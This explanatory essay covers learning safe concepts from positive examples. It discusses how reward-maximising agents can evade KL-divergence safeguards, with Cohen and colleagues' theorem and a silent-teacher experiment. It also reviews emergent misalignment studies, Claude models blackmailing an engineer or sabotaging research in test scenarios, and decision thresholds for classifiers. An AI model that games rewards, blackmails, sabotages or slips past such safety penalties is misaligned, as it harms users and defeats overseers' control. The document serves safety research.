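In the table, the exception for the next poison starts with a weight of about one in a million, which is too small to affect the learner's verdict but is not zero. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that small weights of this kind can undermine a common safety measure.

The measure belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system to earn as much reward as it can. A designer's reward rarely matches what the designer wants in every case. Developers of language models therefore first train a model to imitate human text, and then penalise the RL agent for departing from this *base policy*. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

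KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the new policy takes a course of action a, β(a) is the probability that the base policy does, and the sum runs over all courses of action. The unit is the *nat*, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A policy that always does something the base policy does with probability p has a divergence of at least ln(1/p). A *KL budget* of 10 nats therefore allows an agent to do reliably what the base policy does once in 22,000 times, and 20 nats allows once in 485 million.

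This would be a strong safeguard if the base policy were the trusted person, because anything that person would never do would carry an infinite penalty. But the base policy only imitates the person. Suppose the person never presses a button and the imitator presses it 1 per cent of the time. By the measure that its training minimises, the imitator is off by only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has zero divergence from it, even though the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

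Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program able to predict what the person will do, and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length. Let U be the utility the agent maximises, and let E be an event that happens now for the first time. For any utility v below the best the agent could expect, some policy achieves more than v and diverges from the imitator by less than

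Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·q) + d bits.

Here q is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant for a few standard pieces of code. Cohen and colleagues admit that the third term is hard to interpret, but point out that one can choose v so that the product v·q is a simple number, perhaps with some loss of utility.

For any program s on the imitator's list, the proof constructs a variant that does what s does until E happens, then searches for a policy that achieves more than v and follows it. This variant is at most Δ bits longer than s, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so training data from before E can't change the ratio of their weights. Since every program on the list has such a variant, the variants together hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the posterior. The imitator therefore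 gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the utility-seeking policy gives it, so the divergence can't exceed Δ bits.

If Δ is 100 bits, the switch uses at most about 69 nats of the agent's budget, whether the agent then acts a hundred times or a million. Neither the person's own behaviour nor the amount of training data appears in the bound. An agent can also save its budget by imitating the base policy until something simple and new happens.

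More data helps little, because simple events that have not yet occurred run out extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the fact that every time step is new, but even a very late one can have a short description, such as "step 10^12" for the trillionth step of an agent's life.

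The simplicity prior plays a different role here than in the burrito problem, where the learner adopted a rule that was too simple. The ideal imitator may assign almost all its probability to the person continuing to behave well after E, and if run on its own, it would nearly always behave well too. The harm comes from the agent, which searches for whatever the imitator has failed to rule out.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a budget well below Δ may still constrain the agent. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the high-utility policy is bad. For that, they rely on earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that, when resources are limited, optimising only some of the features people care about can do arbitrarily great harm to the rest.

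Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues considered a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the agent's policy and the base policy give to any set of outcomes. Under this limit, the only actions that become more likely are those the agent rates as optimal, even if the base policy copies the trusted person perfectly. The researchers also proposed a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when unsure, but no practical version existed.

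### The silent teacher

To see whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was then close to the state of the art. The unmodified model played a student in a written conversation, and an RL agent built on the same model played the teacher. A small sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, the word fragments such models write.

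Developers usually apply a fixed KL penalty to each token. When Cohen and colleagues tried this, the penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, and a larger penalty kept it from learning anything. They therefore set a limit on the total KL divergence over the conversation, which the agent's network could not exceed, and gradually raised it to 10 or 20 nats.

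With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then replied with nothing too, and each of its empty replies scored 0.5 because the classifier rated them as neutral. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more of these exchanges into 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing, and it gave empty replies less reliably. In both cases, it used much of its budget in the first few replies, after which continuing to give empty replies used very little.

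GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats away from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. They also doubled the length of the conversation while keeping the total budget fixed, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a total budget of 10 nats and became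 more frequent with 20. They advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say both the model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment also didn't test one step of their argument, that policies with nearly the highest possible reward have short descriptions. Silence is simple, but not because it earns the most reward. The ideal imitator in the theorem is also unrealistic, since no computer can consider every program.

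Another, simpler explanation is that language models tend to continue any pattern in the text so far, so a few empty replies make further ones likely. This is a preference for simple continuations, but it falls well short of showing that the model weights whole behaviours by 2^(−K).

### How far neural networks share the bias

Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Nobody can directly measure the description length of a rule inside a large network, so the evidence comes from how networks behave when several rules fit their training data.

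In a well-studied case called *emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues found by accident that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Others have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, with unpopular tastes in art and music, and with reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat for reward. In each case the training examples fit both a narrow rule, such as "give harmful answers to medical questions", and a broad one, such as "give harmful answers". The narrow rule is more complex because it has an extra condition, and without examples from outside medicine, that condition doesn't make the rule fit the training data any better.

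Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared the two solutions inside the same models. The broad one fit the training data better and was more robust to disturbances. Models learned the narrow one only when the researchers added a KL penalty, which their earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, explains was used to preserve behaviour in other domains. These models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The penalty thus replaced the missing negative examples. One commenter on the update suggested that a conditional policy has to find a correlation between input and output, while a change of personality doesn't, but added that the distinction isn't very crisp.

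These results resemble the arithmetic of exceptions, but they measure training loss and stability, which relate to bits only by analogy. The preference was also not obvious in advance. Soligo and colleagues cite a survey, registered before the result was known, in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

The preference also seems hard to remove by changing the training procedure. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, hoping that training would reach a different solution. They did not find runs that fit the narrow data equally well while keeping the model better aligned elsewhere. They could, however, use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions would draw misaligned answers, which suggests that the model's earlier training shapes where the behaviour spreads.

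In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far emergent misalignment spreads. They fine-tuned open models from several families on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They asked each model up to 822 questions that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. They also used the original model, before fine-tuning, to measure how far each question's internal representation was from the average for the training prompts. Answers tended to be less malicious the farther the question was from that average, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

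The figure somewhat overstates how well the prediction works, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the best-performing layer of each network. Even so, the result doesn't fit a plane with an unlimited region behind it. The learned behaviour fades with distance, as it would with a conservative boundary, but the distance depends on how similar things are in the model's own representation. Rewriting the training data in another format, for instance as code instead of advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent, even though the content stayed the same.

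Superficial features can also affect whether a model seems to recover from misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that the effect depended largely on the length of the responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Length may have been an easy feature that happened to separate the two sets of examples, like brightness in the tank parable.

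### Training that spreads too little

Neural networks do not always learn the broadest simple rule. If they did, a few examples of good conduct should make a model behave well everywhere, but the effects of safety training are often too narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in Anthropic's Claude models, which in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research to reach a goal. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. Misconduct on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

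They then rewrote the training responses so that the assistant also reasoned about its values before declining. This cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much such data cut it to about 1 per cent. A much smaller dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, did equally well on the test despite looking quite different from it. The advice data also produced the best overall score on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on close copies of the test did not improve results on held-out audits, even when it improved the test score.

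Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Yet in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

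For a prohibition, being too narrow is the dangerous kind of error, because "don't blackmail the engineer in this story" doesn't cover other kinds of misconduct. A simplicity prior seems to favour a rule like "don't harm people to reach a goal", which is broader and hardly longer.

Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, including stories about badly behaved AIs. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chats without software tools, but in the test the model used tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training chats sped up the model's improvement on the test, even though no chat required a tool.

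One could reconcile this with a simplicity bias by measuring simplicity from where the model starts. Fine-tuning would then favour the smallest change that fits the new examples, which might be a change to the model's overall character in one case and a local change in another. But this account can explain both broad and narrow spread, so it predicts neither unless someone can measure the size of each change before training. The distances that Li and colleagues recorded before training begin to do this, though they cover only harmful fine-tuning.

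The rewritten transcripts suggest that including the assistant's reasons is a more practical remedy. The assistant declined in both versions, so only its stated reasons could distinguish "avoid this trap" from "act honestly". The wording of those reasons also mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude revised the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. They don't fully understand why their methods work, and most of their experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models.

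## Scoring simplicity and narrowness together

The learner learned nothing about poison from good burritos because it ignored how the trainers had chosen them. Suppose instead it knows that the trainers drew their examples at random from everything the concept includes. If the concept included many poisonous burritos, we would expect some of the examples to be poisonous, so each wholesome one is evidence for a narrower rule. A standard score combines this evidence with a penalty for longer descriptions.

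### A message in two parts

Imagine sending someone a set of examples in as few bits as possible. The message first states a rule, then uses the rule to state the examples more briefly. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, write its length as

C(h, E) = C(h) + C(E|h),

where C(h) is the number of bits needed to state rule h, and C(E|h) is the number needed to state the examples E to someone who already knows h. An efficient code spends log₂(1/p) bits on something with probability p, so the rule with the shortest message is also the one with the highest posterior probability. As with the simplicity prior, each bit of difference doubles the odds.

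If h accepts |h| instances and each example is an independent random draw from them, every example has probability 1/|h|. With K(h) again standing for the description length, the message for n examples takes

K(h) + n log₂|h| bits.

K(h) favours simple rules, and n log₂|h| favours narrow ones. Only the second term grows with n, so narrowness matters more with every example. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum called this the *size principle*. His *A Bayesian framework for concept learning* (1999) introduced the problem with a number game much like Yudkowsky's.

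*Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006), a summary of that thesis, uses a concept on the numbers from 1 to 100 with 16, 8, 2 and 64 as random examples. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit, but 50 of the numbers are even and only six are powers of two, so the four draws are almost 5,000 times as probable if the concept is "powers of two". "Powers of two except 32" makes them about twice as probable again, because it accepts only five numbers, and only its low prior probability counts against it.

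A learner that has no negative examples can fail if its score leaves out the size term. Sharma and colleagues compared their score with an earlier one that adds a rule's length to its number of errors. When all the examples are positive, the best rule under the earlier score is "accept everything", which is as short as possible and makes no errors. An approximate version of the message-length score improved accuracy in this situation by 9.2 percentage points on average.

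### The four rules from 1 to 100

The score needs a limited range, because "all odd numbers" would otherwise accept infinitely many numbers. We use the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and assume for now that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are random draws from the concept. In this range, "all odd numbers" accepts 50 numbers, while the other three rules still accept 9, 7 and 4.

There are 4,950 ways to choose two endpoints between 1 and 100, so stating them takes log₂ 4,950, or about 12.3 bits. Each example then takes log₂ 9 bits under "odd numbers from 3 to 19", about 2.5 fewer than the log₂ 50 bits it takes under "all odd numbers". Four examples save 9.9 bits, which is less than the endpoints take. Five save 12.4 bits, so "odd numbers from 3 to 19" gives the shorter total description by a tenth of a bit. After ten examples, the odds in its favour are more than 5,000 to 1.

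Restricting the rule to primes saves only another 0.36 bits per example. If stating "prime" takes five more bits than stating "odd" (an invented figure), the prime rule scores better than "odd numbers from 3 to 19" once there are at least 14 examples.

Choosing four numbers out of 100 takes 21.9 bits, so the bare list "3, 5, 13, 19" takes 9.6 more bits to state than "odd numbers from 3 to 19". The list saves 1.2 bits on each example, so its total message becomes the shorter one at the ninth example, but only if all nine draws landed on those four numbers. The table gives the message lengths in that case, without the few bits needed to say "odd" or "list".

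| Rule | 4 draws | 5 draws | 9 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 22.6 | 28.2 | 50.8 | 112.9 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.8 | 75.7 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 42.5 | 73.4 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 29.9 | 31.9 | 39.9 | 61.9 |

Nine random draws from the odd numbers between 3 and 19 would produce four or fewer different numbers only about 6 per cent of the time, so repetition is evidence that nothing else belongs to the concept. New numbers weaken the case for a list of only the observed numbers, because the list has to grow to include them. If the draws eventually produced all seven primes, listing them would take 33.9 bits, compared with 17.3 for the prime rule. Since the list and the rule accept the same seven numbers, further examples would not change that difference. No two burritos are identical down to the last atom, so a list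 of exact burritos gets longer with every example, and there are no repeats to offset the added length.

On the range from 1 to 1,000,000, specifying the endpoints takes 38.9 bits, but they shorten the encoding of each example by 15.8 bits, so "odd numbers from 3 to 19" starts to score best at the third example instead of the fifth. The examples are the same, so any balance point found this way depends partly on the choice of range.

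### Examples that someone picked first and labelled later

In the game on Arbital, the questioner named 3, 5, 13 and 19 without knowing whether they belonged to the concept, so the numbers were not drawn from it. The questioner is equally likely to name 3 whichever rule is true, and once 3 is named, every consistent rule predicts "yes" with certainty. The size term therefore drops out and only K(h) remains, so "all odd numbers" stays ahead however many small odd numbers the questioner tries.

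Psychologists call this *weak sampling*, and call drawing examples from the concept itself *strong sampling*. Murphy uses 16, 8, 2 and 64 again to show how little a learner gains from weak sampling. If "powers of two", "even numbers" and "all numbers below 100" start with equal weight, their weights stay equal after these examples. The learner then gives 88 a two-thirds chance of belonging to the concept and 87 a one-third chance, and a hundred more powers of two would not change either figure.

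Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, consider a teacher who decides to give a negative example and picks it at random from everything outside the concept. The probability of each example is 1 divided by the number of excluded instances, so it is higher under broader rules. "All odd numbers" excludes 50 of the numbers up to 100, and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" excludes 91, so each such negative example shifts the score by 0.9 bits towards the broader rule. Three of them cancel about one positive example. When both rules accept only a tiny part of the range, a negative example hardly affects the comparison.

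Real training sets often fit neither description. Ten thousand screwdrivers from a warehouse are roughly a random sample of what factories produce, but a user would also accept designs that no factory makes. If the learner treats the warehouse screwdrivers as a random sample of everything acceptable, it will confidently exclude those designs, which is a safe mistake for a goal classifier.

### How people judge the same examples

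Tenenbaum's *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* tested whether people apply the size principle. Six people saw dots on a screen and were told these were random examples of healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol. They then guessed the rectangle containing all the healthy levels. Each person did this 216 times, with between 2 and 50 dots. Their rectangles extended further beyond the dots when the dots were more spread out, and less far when there were more dots. A learner that always chose the narrowest rectangle would leave no margin around the dots, and one that assumed weak sampling would leave the same margin every time.

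A learner that averages over all possible rectangles, weighting each by the size principle, reproduces the pattern. The one-dimensional case is simple. Suppose n examples span a range r, and the prior treats all locations and scales alike. The probability that a point at distance d outside this range belongs to the concept is then

(r/(r + d))^(n−1).

With three examples spanning 10 units, a point 10 units outside that span has a 25 per cent chance of belonging to the concept. With eleven examples over the same span, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. If the learner accepts every point with at least an even chance of belonging, its boundary moves from 4.1 units outside the bounding box with three examples to 0.7 units outside with eleven.

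Tenenbaum's six people all heard the same account of where the dots came from. Voorspoels and colleagues varied what people were told about where the examples came from, after first establishing an odd effect of negative examples. In one scenario, people learned that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain and judged whether Bach's does too. Negative examples normally make people less willing to generalise, but adding one from a neighbouring category, such as the fact that Metallica's music does not elicit alpha waves, made them more willing. People apparently inferred from the negative example where the category ended, and the explanations they wrote shifted in the same direction.

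In a later experiment, the effect remained when people thought a helpful person had put the facts together, but disappeared when they believed the facts were random observations. The same labels can therefore support different boundaries, depending on what the learner believes about its teacher. A learner that expects help might take one burrito with botulinum as an example of poisons in general, or it might conclude that a helpful trainer would have mentioned ricin if ricin mattered.

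Language models may settle on a short rule sooner than people do. In a version of the number game in *CogGym* (2026), people saw 15, 39 and 35 as outputs of an unknown program, and only two of 11 thought that 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted 41 in all ten runs, on the grounds that it is odd. The two-part score on the range from 1 to 100 favors the models' rule. Limiting the rule to odd numbers from 15 to 39 saves less than 6 bits over three examples, but specifying the endpoints takes 12.3 bits. The researchers selected this case because models and people disagreed strongly on it, so it can't show how often they disagree.

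### How large is a set of burritos?

One can count the odd numbers up to 100, but the size of a set of burritos depends on how one measures it. *Learning from Positive Data* (Muggleton, 1996) measures the size of the set a rule covers by the probability that an instance from the natural distribution satisfies the rule. Its score balances the rule's description length against this probability.

With m positive examples, a learner using this score has an expected error of at most (2.33 + 2 ln m)/m. For a similar learner that also receives negative examples, the bound is (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m. With 1,000 examples, the bounds are 1.6 and 1.5 per cent, so negative examples hardly improve the guarantee. The result assumes that the learner knows both the natural distribution and the prior from which the true rule is drawn, and that no rule accepts more than half of ordinary instances.

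These bounds cover errors on ordinary cases, where poisoned burritos are rare. Suppose one burrito in a million is poisoned and the clause "nothing poisonous in it" again adds 50 bits to the concept's description. Excluding a millionth of the set saves about 1.4 millionths of a bit per example, so the learner would need some 35 million good burritos before the clause saved more bits than it added.

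Counting arrangements of atoms gives a very different answer, because most arrangements that resemble a burrito would be toxic. If only one in 2,000 were safe, each good example would save 11 bits, and Yudkowsky's five burritos would justify the clause.

Jessica Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* (2015) considers this second approach, in which a learner searches for a simple set of good burritos and assumes that the training burritos are uniform samples from it. Taylor thought this assumption was too strong. Cooks do not choose evenly among all acceptable arrangements of atoms, so a learner that assumes they do will treat an arrangement's absence from the training data as stronger evidence against it than it is.

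Taylor also expected the method to favour burritos of low complexity. The atoms of a warm, irregular burrito can be arranged in vastly more ways than those of a small, cold, crystalline one, so adding all the crystalline burritos to the set barely enlarges it and barely lengthens the message. If they make up a billionth of the set and excluding them takes 20 bits, the exclusion shortens the total message only after about 14 billion examples.

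Taylor's next variant assumed that the samples come from a universal prior restricted to the good set, which makes simple burritos more probable than complicated ones. Crystalline burritos then take up a large share of the set's probability, so including them now carries a significant penalty. Taylor concluded that this solves the problem with low-complexity burritos, but she still thought the sampling assumption was too strong and the results were unlikely to be reasonable.

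The score penalises a rule for the total size of what it wrongly includes, however harmful that is. A rule can therefore include a lethal region with almost no penalty if the region is tiny by the chosen measure, as rare poisons are under Muggleton's measure and crystalline burritos are under the uniform one. A system that searches for unusual instances may still find that region.

### Learning a language without corrections

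Linguists have long debated the same conflict, because children seem to learn grammar with little or no correction. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) gives the example of a child who hears "He's taller than she is". The child could conclude that speakers may always shorten "is", which would wrongly permit "He is taller than she's". Every correct sentence the child hears will fit that rule.

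One response to this problem is the *subset principle*, under which the learner guesses the smallest language that fits the sentences heard so far, because a later sentence can show that a guess is too small but not that it is too large. This applies the narrowest boundary to grammar, so it works only if something else, such as an innate constraint, rules out a language made up of only the sentences already heard.

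Memory causes a further difficulty. A child who retains only the current sentence has to guess the smallest language that contains it, and so gives up any construction the sentence doesn't use. Remembering every sentence avoids this, but then the guessed language must also include every slip of the tongue the child has heard.

Hsu and colleagues respond with the two-part score, which adds a restriction to the grammar only when the restriction saves more bits than it takes to state. A grammar that allows "than she's" must reserve some probability for it, so encoding "than she is" takes more bits. If that grammar gave each form half the probability, the restriction would save one bit per "than she is" sentence. A restriction that takes 50 bits to state would save that many after about 50 such sentences, without anyone correcting the child.

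They also review theorems about an ideal learner that considers every computable way of generating speech. Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the speech the learner hears. If the learner guesses each next word, the expected number of ungrammatical guesses over an endless stream of speech is at most

K(μ)/ln 2.

For a program of 1,000 bits, this is about 1,443 guesses. Excessive caution has a limit as well. The expected number of times that the learner underestimates the probability of the actual next word by a factor of f or more is at most

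K(μ)/log₂(f/e),

for any f greater than e (about 2.72). With f at 100 and the same program, that is about 192 words. The ideal learner therefore eventually stops making both kinds of error at any appreciable rate, and it needs no negative examples.

No computer can run this learner exactly, and *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) objects that the theorems don't show that learning is feasible with limited time and data. It argues that feasible learning requires a restricted set of candidate grammars. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) instead studies a learner that starts from the space of all computations.

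Hsu and colleagues accept that the choice of description language is crucial in practice. They cite estimates by Hsu and Chater of how much ordinary English a learner would need before particular restrictions saved more description length than they added. The estimates ranged from a few months' worth to more than a lifetime's. By this measure, some rules that linguists had considered unlearnable are easy to learn, while others would have to come from something other than the English a learner hears.

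The error bounds also apply only to predictions about what speakers will say next, so they don't limit how badly the learner might misjudge a sentence designed to mislead it.

### The thing most likely to be a burrito

A learner can use these scores without committing to the best-scoring rule. In Christiano's proposal, for example, the system makes the thing most likely to be a burrito rather than the most burrito-like thing. He noted that this approach, like Yudkowsky's, depends on a good distribution over what "burrito" means.

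The number game shows why this might work. After four random draws on the range from 1 to 100, the scores in the table give "all odd numbers" a probability of 82 per cent, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" 16 per cent, the prime rule 1.4 per cent and the bare list 0.5 per cent. For each new number, the probabilities of the rules that accept it add up to the following.

| New number | Probability that it belongs |
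|---|---|
| 7, 11 or 17 | 99.5% |
| 9 or 15 | 98.1% |
| Any other odd number, such as 99 | 82.3% |

A system that picks the number most likely to belong to the concept will choose 7, 11 or 17, even though it assigns most of its probability to "all odd numbers". It behaves conservatively without having learned a conservative concept. Weak sampling would give the same ranking, but 99 would have a 99.98 per cent probability of belonging. If the system was also designed to save resources, and 99 took slightly fewer to make, the small difference in probability might not stop it from choosing 99.

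These four rules are an easy case because each accepts everything the next one accepts, so the safest choices lie near the examples. Yudkowsky's example of stale and fresh burritos is harder. If some labels may be wrong, the learner can't be sure how fresh a burrito has to be, and a fresher one is always more likely to qualify. Rules that also set an upper limit on freshness counter this by rejecting burritos above the limit, but they take more bits to state. Yudkowsky thought it possible, but not obvious, that including such rules in the mixture would solve the problem automatically.

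He also imagined a system that learns to model how people recognise burritos. It might then show them a weird object whose appearance makes them suddenly certain that it is a burrito. Averaging does not prevent this if all the probable hypotheses define a burrito by what people would say, because the object would count as a burrito under every one of them.

Yudkowsky did not rule out Christiano's approach. He thought that trying to satisfy many hypotheses at once could be a way to implement conservatism. This may differ from maximising their average, though he thought that even maximising the average might turn out to be conservative in practice. But he suggested that building the caution in directly might be more tractable for systems not far beyond human ability.

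## Thresholds when one kind of error costs more

A system that can estimate how likely something is to be a safe burrito still needs a threshold for accepting it. In standard decision theory, that threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that accepting a good instance gains B, accepting a bad one loses C, and rejecting an instance changes nothing. If an instance is good with probability p, accepting it is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is more than zero when

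p > C/(B + C).

If serving a good burrito has a value of 1 and serving a poisoned one has a value of −100, the robot should serve a burrito only if the probability that it is good is at least 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule for any costs of the four possible outcomes and showed that the decision depends on a single number, which here is the ratio C/B. Designers therefore only have to decide how many good burritos would offset one poisoning, without giving either a monetary value. Elkan advised them to measure every outcome against the same baseline, the situation before the decision. Someone who counts a good burrito as a gain of 1 when the robot serves it and also as a loss of 1 when it doesn't counts it twice, and gets a threshold of 0.980 instead of 0.990.

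It can be right to risk the less harmful mistake even when it is the more likely one. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses the bank $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a fraudulent payment loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of x. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15 per cent, and a $10,000 payment if it is above 2.1 per cent.

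For a prohibition classifier the sides swap. Let q be the probability that an ingredient is poisonous, and suppose that wrongly blocking a harmless ingredient costs 1 and missing a poison costs 100. Blocking then costs 1 − q on average and allowing costs 100q, so the robot should block whenever

q > 1/(1 + 100) = 0.0099.

Both thresholds express the same standard, since being 99 per cent sure that something is safe means leaving a 1 per cent chance that it isn't. But this standard makes "food" a narrow concept and "poison" a wide one. If a designer mistakenly used 0.99 for both, the robot would cook with an ingredient it rates as 98 per cent likely to be poisonous.

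### The price of asking

The robot may also be able to ask someone. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a system that can decline to classify a case. In the simplest version, where each error carries a penalty of 1 and each referral a penalty of t, the system should answer only if its chance of being wrong is at most t.

When one error is worse than the other, there are two thresholds. Suppose each referral carries a penalty of r and the person always answers correctly. Referring an item is worth pB − r on average, which is better than rejecting it if p is above r/B, and better than accepting it if p is below 1 − r/C. With B = 1, C = 100 and r = 0.2, the robot should reject an item if p is below 0.2, accept it if p is above 0.998, and refer it otherwise.

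| Price of a referral | Reject below | Accept above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.9998 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 or more | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Allowing referral at a penalty of 0.2 improves both kinds of decision. Without it, the robot would throw away every burrito whose probability of being good is between 0.2 and 0.990, including many good ones, and would serve those between 0.990 and 0.998 without a check. For the prohibition, with the same penalties, the robot should refer any ingredient whose probability of being poisonous is between 0.002 and 0.8.

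The rule is useful only if abstaining carries a penalty. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had language models check scientific claims. They assumed that endorsing an unsupported claim is worse than rejecting a supported one, and that abstaining carries no penalty. Under those assumptions alone, the best system never answers, so they judged their systems by the error rate at each level of coverage. They found that withholding the least confident answers cut errors substantially at moderate coverage for all six models.

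Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases the system declines at each threshold. Suppose that raising the permitted chance of error from 4 to 5 per cent lets the system answer 1,000 more cases. Each has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so they add between 40 and 50 errors. Adding up such steps gives the total number of errors without requiring the right answers, as long as the system's probabilities are correct.

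### When nobody can name the costs

Few designers could say how much worse it is to accept a poisonous burrito than to reject a good one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how bad a needless handover is compared with a missed one. Their method instead lets the user set an acceptable error rate. It ranks cases by a trained network's confidence, then uses a labelled sample to find the lowest confidence at which the error rate among the answered cases stays within that limit.

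On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network had an error rate of 6.5 per cent when it had to classify every image. When it could decline to classify some images, and the error rate on the rest was limited to 1 per cent, it classified 79 per cent of the test images and was wrong on 0.9 per cent of those. With a limit of 5 per cent, it classified 96 per cent. The method guarantees the limit with a probability of 99.9 per cent, provided that new images come from the same distribution as the sample.

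A limit on the overall error rate is a poor safeguard when the dangerous class is rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that allows everything is wrong only 0.01 per cent of the time. *Neyman-Pearson classification* avoids this by treating the two kinds of error separately. It sets a limit α on one error rate and makes the other as low as possible:

minimise R₂ subject to R₁ ≤ α.

For a goal classifier, R₁ is the share of bad instances it accepts and R₂ is the share of good instances it rejects. The best rule ranks instances by how much more common they are among good instances than among bad ones, then accepts from the top of the ranking until R₁ reaches its limit.

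To see what we lose by setting a limit, suppose the robot gives each burrito a test score. Bad burritos score 0 on average and good ones score 2, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Limit on the share of bad burritos accepted | Good burritos rejected | Implied cost ratio C/B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 63% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 86% | 65 |

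The last column assumes that half of all burritos are good. With a limit of 1 per cent, a burrito that only just passes is 14 times as likely to be good as bad. Setting the threshold there makes sense only for someone who thinks accepting a bad burrito does 14 times as much harm as accepting a good one does good. If nine burritos in ten were good, the same limit would imply a ratio of 128. So designers who set a limit because they can't put numbers on the harm and benefit are still choosing a ratio between them, and that ratio changes with the share of good burritos. A limit is still easier to discuss and check than a penalty for each bad burrito accepted.

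Neyman-Pearson classification limits one error rate, but the other can become very large. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, show this with data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. When one error rate was limited to 25 per cent, the other was well above 25 per cent. If the two classes overlap heavily, no classifier that must classify every case can keep both rates low.

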